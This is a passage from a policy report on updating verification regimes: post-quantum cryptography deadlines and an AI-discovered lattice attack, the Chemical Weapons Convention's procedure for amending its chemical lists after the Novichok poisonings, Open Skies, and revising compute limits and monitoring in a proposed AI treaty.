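| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms |
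| 2 January 2030 | Civilian federal agencies | Support for TLS 1.3 or a successor |
| 31 December 2030 | High-value and high-impact federal systems | Post-quantum key exchange |
| 31 December 2031 | The same systems | Post-quantum signatures |
| End of 2035 | Everyone who follows NIST's standards | No more use of the older public-key methods |

According to Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems, and Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish in 2029. NIST thinks adoption throughout deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years. Counting from the 2024 standards, that would be 2034 to 2044, so the last deadline in the table is close to the optimistic end of that range.

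Downgrade attacks remain possible until the old methods are gone. If a client still accepts servers that offer only elliptic curves, an attacker with a fast enough quantum computer could carry out an attack like Logjam by removing the post-quantum option and finding the secret before the handshake ends. Vought tells agencies to ensure that administrators can restrict devices to acceptable algorithms. He also wants the algorithm set in a configuration file, so that changing it does not require new software.

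Neither measure helps with a key that a manufacturer has fixed in a chip. Vought says the attestation that devices use to prove their identity must also move to post-quantum algorithms, or attackers could impersonate the devices. An AI chip made in 2027 with an elliptic-curve signing key might still be in use in 2033, two years after the deadline for signatures on important federal systems. If a quantum computer could break that key by then, anyone who had one could forge the chip's reports, and the verifier would accept them.

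### A new attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published mathematical results by an unreleased Claude model about the foundation of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking either standard means solving a large set of equations in which every answer contains a small random error. Without the errors, a computer could easily solve the equations.

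In an unstructured lattice, 256 equations with 256 unknowns need a table of 65,536 numbers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, in which each row of the table is a shifted copy of the row above with some signs changed, so one row of 256 numbers describes the whole table. This makes keys far smaller but creates a pattern that an attacker might exploit. Until now, the best practical attacks had not used this pattern.

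Claude found a quantum algorithm that does exploit it. For a row of length n and a fixed number of such blocks, the running time grows roughly like n^(log n), whereas cryptographers had expected exponential growth. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log₂ n) from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that these structured problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers in theory, although he expected the algorithm to be impractical even on a working quantum computer.

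The constants matter enormously at the sizes people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that breaking even the smallest settings of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Trying every key of the 128-bit AES cipher takes 2^128 attempts, which is already out of reach. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding more blocks and keeping n at 256, which is not the kind of growth that favours the attack. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the group as a new panel of 21 experts. The group still expects improvements to the attack in the near future, but does not know whether they will make the standards any easier to break.

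Claude found no better attack on mainstream unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group advised users to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer operations. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and asked organisations to speed up their transition. It also wanted cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections given what AI can now do.

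### Why agility matters while the standards stand

Both main standards use the same family of mathematics, so a practical version of the attack could break both key exchange and signatures. The usual hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM would not help. It protects against someone who breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, but the new attack needs a quantum computer, and one able to run it could also break X25519. This is probably why the Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends hybrids of schemes based on different mathematics, and systems that let users replace a scheme quickly.

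Some post-quantum schemes have failed with much less warning than SHA-1. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived several rounds of NIST's selection, in about an hour on a single processor core. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was affected. If AI continues to speed up this kind of research, users may have less time to switch than the twelve years between the first warning about SHA-1 and a practical attack.

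Ryan, who works at the security firm Trail of Bits, advises current users of ML-KEM and ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change is more likely to expose their data than the new attack is. This advice is sensible for systems that can change later, but less reassuring for owners of devices with a fixed algorithm. The US National Security Agency's advisory of 2 December tells organisations to identify equipment they cannot patch.

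Agility also requires an alternative that is ready to use. For signatures, NIST has already approved SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions, but Vought puts the signatures at tens of kilobytes, and signing is slower. For key exchange, NIST chose HQC in 2025 as a backup to ML-KEM because it uses a different branch of mathematics. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026), HQC is still unfinished. If ML-KEM failed now, even a federal agency with fully agile systems would have no other NIST-approved post-quantum method of key exchange to switch to.

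## The Chemical Weapons Convention and lists that can be amended

Changing a treaty requires rival governments to agree, whereas a few large companies can change the cryptography of most web traffic. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, has a simplified procedure for changing its technical parts. Its members first used it to add chemicals to the treaty's lists after a poisoning in England in 2018.

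### A general ban and three lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A chemist who invents a new poison to kill people has therefore made a banned weapon, even if nobody else knows about it.

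Inspectors cannot look for every possible poison in every factory, so declarations and routine inspections follow three lists, called Schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few uses except as weapons, such as sarin, and the other two cover chemicals with wider legitimate uses. The Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty. Chlorine is on none of the lists, but using it as a weapon still breaches the treaty, as Chemistry World notes.

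A new chemical can make the convention's lists obsolete without making its ban obsolete. If a treaty relied only on a FLOP limit, no broader rule would still apply once that limit became obsolete.

Governments are now arguing over how far the general ban reaches. In February 2026, five European countries said that Russia had used epibatidine, a toxin from South American dart frogs, to kill the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024. They referred the case to the OPCW, according to Gulf Today's *Russia poisoned Navalny with dart frog toxin, European nations say* (2026). Epibatidine is not on the Schedules. Russia denies the accusation and argues that the substance falls outside the Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. That argument looks weak because most toxins are also toxic chemicals, whatever organism they come from, as Lieber Institute's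 *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* explains. But a purpose-based ban gives an accused state more to dispute than a list does.

### The procedure for changing a list

The Convention is very difficult to amend through the ordinary procedure. A third of the members must support holding a special conference, a majority of all members must vote in favour, and nobody may vote against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment.

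The simplified procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* covers administrative and technical changes to the annexes, including all changes to the lists of chemicals:

1. Any member state sends a proposal to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW.
2. The Director-General evaluates its consequences within 60 days.
3. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
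4. The recommendation becomes final if no member objects within another 90 days.
5. If a member does object, the Conference of all the members decides at its next session. It seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority.
6. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference chooses another period.

States do not have to ratify changes to the lists. If no state objects, a proposal can take effect in about a year, even if every step takes the maximum time allowed. A single state can delay a change by objecting, but it cannot block it.

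The drafters excluded some subjects from this procedure, including the rules for challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another at short notice. Other members therefore cannot tighten the rules a state accepted in the 1990s by treating the change as a technical matter.

### From Salisbury to a longer list

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Western governments knew of them by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments did not propose listing them for fear of exposing intelligence sources and advertising a new weapon. A former Soviet chemist later published what he said were their structures. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but could not confirm the published claims. The lists were incomplete for two decades, and some members knew this, while routine inspections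 continued to look for the older agents.

On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury. They survived. Nearly four months later, a woman in nearby Amesbury sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same substance, and she died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

Guatemala, Italy and Russia raised the possibility of new measures in April 2018. Kelle writes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) that the states calling for changes to the lists did not fully realize that one of them had to submit a formal proposal. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted one on 16 October, more than seven months after the Salisbury attack.

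| Step in the joint proposal | Date | Days since submission |
|---|---|---|
| Three states submit the proposal | 16 October 2018 | 0 |
| The Director-General issues an evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| The Executive Council recommends adoption | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Russia objects | 9 April 2019 | 175 |
| The Conference adopts the proposal | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
| The Director-General notifies the members | 10 December 2019 | 420 |
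| The new entries take effect | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

The officials used almost all the time the treaty allowed. Without Russia's objection, the proposal would have become final in April 2019 and taken effect that October, so the objection delayed it by about eight months.

Russia had made its own proposal in November 2018, with five groups of chemicals. The Council rejected it because members could not agree that one group met the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi objected to the rejection, which sent this proposal to the Conference too. Russia dropped the disputed group in September 2019. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the adoption of the other four. The Conference approved both proposals by consensus.

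The compromise gave both sides something. Russia's list included two families of carbamates, nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The members agreed despite bitter divisions over Salisbury and chemical attacks in Syria, which is encouraging for anyone designing an AI treaty. But the formal procedure began only after an attack had exposed the gap, and then took almost 20 months.

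### What stayed outside the list

The joint proposal did not name individual chemicals one by one. It described two families, each with a common core and four positions where the side chains can vary. Counting only side chains without rings, Kelle calculates that two positions each have 880 options. The other two form a pair whose order does not matter, which gives 386,760 combinations. One family therefore contains

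880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10^11

possible molecules. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven. Critics of the broad version objected that some of the 300 billion might not be very toxic. That is a fair objection, but a short list would have been much easier to evade by changing one side chain.

Another of Russia's entries covered only one Novichok agent. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that this left a loophole for similar chemicals, and recommended listing the agent's whole chemical family and a related family.

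Navalny survived an earlier poisoning on 20 August 2020, 74 days after the new entries took effect. OPCW (2020) reported that the substance in his blood and urine resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not on the list. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

The general ban still applied, but it did not bring inspectors to the scene. Russia proposed an OPCW visit and a team was ready to leave, but the visit never took place. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia for clarification. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address their questions. The general ban could not replace the declarations and inspections that depend on the list.

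Costanzi and Koblentz note that even when a chemical is added to the list, members do not have to declare facilities they have already dismantled. A month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok programme began. If it finished before the new listing took effect in June 2020, it would have nothing there to declare. A long delay between proposing a rule and applying it gives violators time to remove evidence.

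### The inspectors' reference data

After a chemical is added to the list, inspectors also need reference data to recognise it. Their instruments break a sample into fragments and compare the pattern of fragments with a database of known chemicals. The Executive Council approved data on the newly listed chemicals on 9 March 2021, and the OPCW announced the updated database on 8 June, a year and a day after the list had changed (OPCW, 2021).

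The declaration process also lagged behind the change to the list. The Convention had no explicit rules for what members had to declare after such a change, so the OPCW's staff derived them from provisions written for other situations. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out four cases, depending on whether a facility was already declared and already working with the new chemicals. The first declarations of planned work were due on 2 October 2020, and those of past work on 31 March 2021.

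The database also contains data on some relevant unlisted chemicals, but inspectors may use these data only if the inspected state agrees. The restriction helps protect chemical companies, whose legitimate products an unrestricted search could reveal. It can also stop inspectors from identifying a new agent even when they have the data to do so. An AI monitor that could recognise only declared types of workload would protect a developer's secrets in the same way, but would likewise fail to recognise a new method.

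In a later version of its database, the OPCW still described the chemicals added in 2019 as the recent additions (OPCW, 2026). It had updated the data several times since then. Updating the database is evidently easier than getting the members to extend the list.

### Open Skies and digital cameras

Under the Open Skies Treaty, the verifiers' own equipment changed. From 2002 the treaty let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military sites. Its negotiators had film cameras in mind in 1992, but they also required that the pictures have a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres. A commission of all the members could approve improved sensors by consensus, so members could switch to digital cameras under the same 30-centimetre limit without renegotiating the treaty.

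Each new combination of aircraft and sensors still needed certification. Russia's Tu-214ON, which carried digital cameras, first flew in 2011 and took years to get ready for certification. International experts examined it in less than two weeks in September 2018. The American delegation initially refused to sign the certification, then agreed about a week later.

Keeping the resolution fixed did not end political objections to the Open Skies Treaty. In 2016, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that digital collection and processing would give Russia much more intelligence than film had. Two pictures with the same resolution can reveal different amounts if one is easier to copy, enhance and compare with thousands of others. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, mainly because of wider disputes.

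### Revising the limits in an AI agreement

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues has two layers similar to the Convention's. Its FLOP thresholds correspond to the lists, while its prohibition on research that advances towards superintelligence is closer to the general ban. A developer who found a way to train dangerous models with very little computation could comply with every threshold and still violate the research ban.

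The general layer would be harder to apply to AI. The Salisbury attack left victims and a substance that several laboratories could analyse independently, whereas a secret training run might leave no evidence outside the data centre. Purpose is also ambiguous, because the same experiment might improve a customer-service product or contribute to superintelligence. For ambiguous chemicals, the Convention's test is partly whether the quantity fits the stated purpose. Inspectors of AI projects could apply the same test to chips, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a forbidden project needs.

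Scher and colleagues say that parties could change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and that the research restrictions might eventually extend to other approaches to AI. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be most flexible if few parties have to approve changes.

Two governments can meet faster than 193, but in a council of two each would have a veto, because neither rival would let the other decide alone. Under the chemical treaty, by contrast, two-thirds of the members can overrule an objector. Adding members to the AI council would allow majority voting, but the United States and China would probably insist on keeping their vetoes.

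The timetable matters more for AI than it did for nerve agents. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in computing needs, which makes a fixed amount of computation 3^(t/365) times as useful after t days. Novichoks had existed for decades and did not become easier to make at that rate.

| Interval in the chemical case | Days | Gain in what a fixed amount of training computation achieves |
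|---|---|---|
| Proposal to entry into force, if nobody objects and each step uses all its time | 360 | 3-fold |
| Proposal to entry into force, 2018–2020 | 600 | 6-fold |
| Salisbury attack to entry into force | 826 | 12-fold |
| Salisbury attack to updated inspection data | 1,192 | 36-fold |

If an AI treaty took 600 days to revise its limit, a lawful training run of 10^24 FLOP could by then produce a model as capable as one that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP when the revision was proposed, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used. To hold capability to the original level, the new limit would have to be about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

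A developer who knew a lower limit was coming could train several models in the final 180 days before it took effect, since a thousand H100s could complete about six runs of 10^24 FLOP in that time. A chemical company needs months to prepare declarations and adjust its procedures, but an AI treaty might have to freeze large new runs as soon as somebody proposed a lower limit. The EU can change its compute threshold without a new law, though its procedure also takes months.

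Scher and colleagues recommend starting with a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Such a limit would also allow more time to amend the treaty. A limit ten times lower than necessary would stay low enough for about 765 days at the threefold rate. That is longer than the 600 days from proposal to entry into force, but shorter than the 826 days from the Salisbury attack to entry into force. However, the treaty would prohibit many harmless models in its early years, and their developers would press for a higher limit.

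Harack and colleagues put more weight on making verification robust, so that states would have less to revise. They assume fast algorithmic progress, efficient training at scattered sites, and secret use of AI by armies and intelligence agencies, and that a treaty may have to cover even that use. They intend their methods to work if all of this comes true. Their best practices for verification also include gradual implementation, as well as learning and iteration.

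This approach reduces the number of emergency changes, because a method designed for small data centres still works when training moves out of large ones, but it cannot keep a FLOP limit meaningful. Harack and colleagues' main scheme for data centres would combine special-purpose hardware with a jointly verified facility for private computations. The states could revise the facility's checks much as they would update the rules on a chip, but they would have to agree on each revision. Harack and colleagues expect that regulating the computations in data centres could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. By the estimate of threefold improvement a year, a fixed amount of computation would achieve about 240 times as much by then, so a limit written into a treaty today could be far out of date before the full system was ready to check it.

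### When better monitoring reveals more

All these procedures are based on the assumption that both sides should want better monitoring. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that better monitoring may also expose strategically valuable information. Better AI analysis helps a verifier detect violations, but also helps it infer other things from the same data. Limiting what the verifier sees leaves more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more assurance.

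In the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept and how much spying it feared, not a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

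Daley applies this to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Development could continue, so the benefit to each side would be warning of what the other was doing. A state might accept this limited monitoring if it thought neither side could turn a small lead into a lasting one, but it would have much less reason to give warning if it expected a lead to be decisive.

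A technical upgrade can reopen negotiations over what a state must reveal. Suppose a state accepts power sensors because their readings are too coarse to reveal much about its models. Five years later, better software might recover a model's size or design from the same readings. The sensor and the treaty would be unchanged, but the state would be revealing more than it had agreed to. It might then demand less precise sensors just when new training methods required more precise ones. The United States raised similar objections to digital cameras under the Open Skies Treaty.

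Some upgrades can improve verification without revealing more of the operator's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof can cover a new kind of model and still hide the weights, and an isolated facility can run a better test but release only whether the operator passed. Such designs control what information leaves the system, much as the OPCW controls which data its inspectors can use on site. However, each new test needs the operator's consent, and a state can refuse a test it suspects would reveal too much.

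The Chemical Weapons Convention allows quick updates to its lists of chemicals but protects its rules on challenge inspections from such changes. An AI treaty could likewise make its FLOP limits easier to change than its rules on what inspectors may see. The two would be harder to keep separate in an AI treaty, because software that recognises a new kind of training may need to examine data that the old software ignored.
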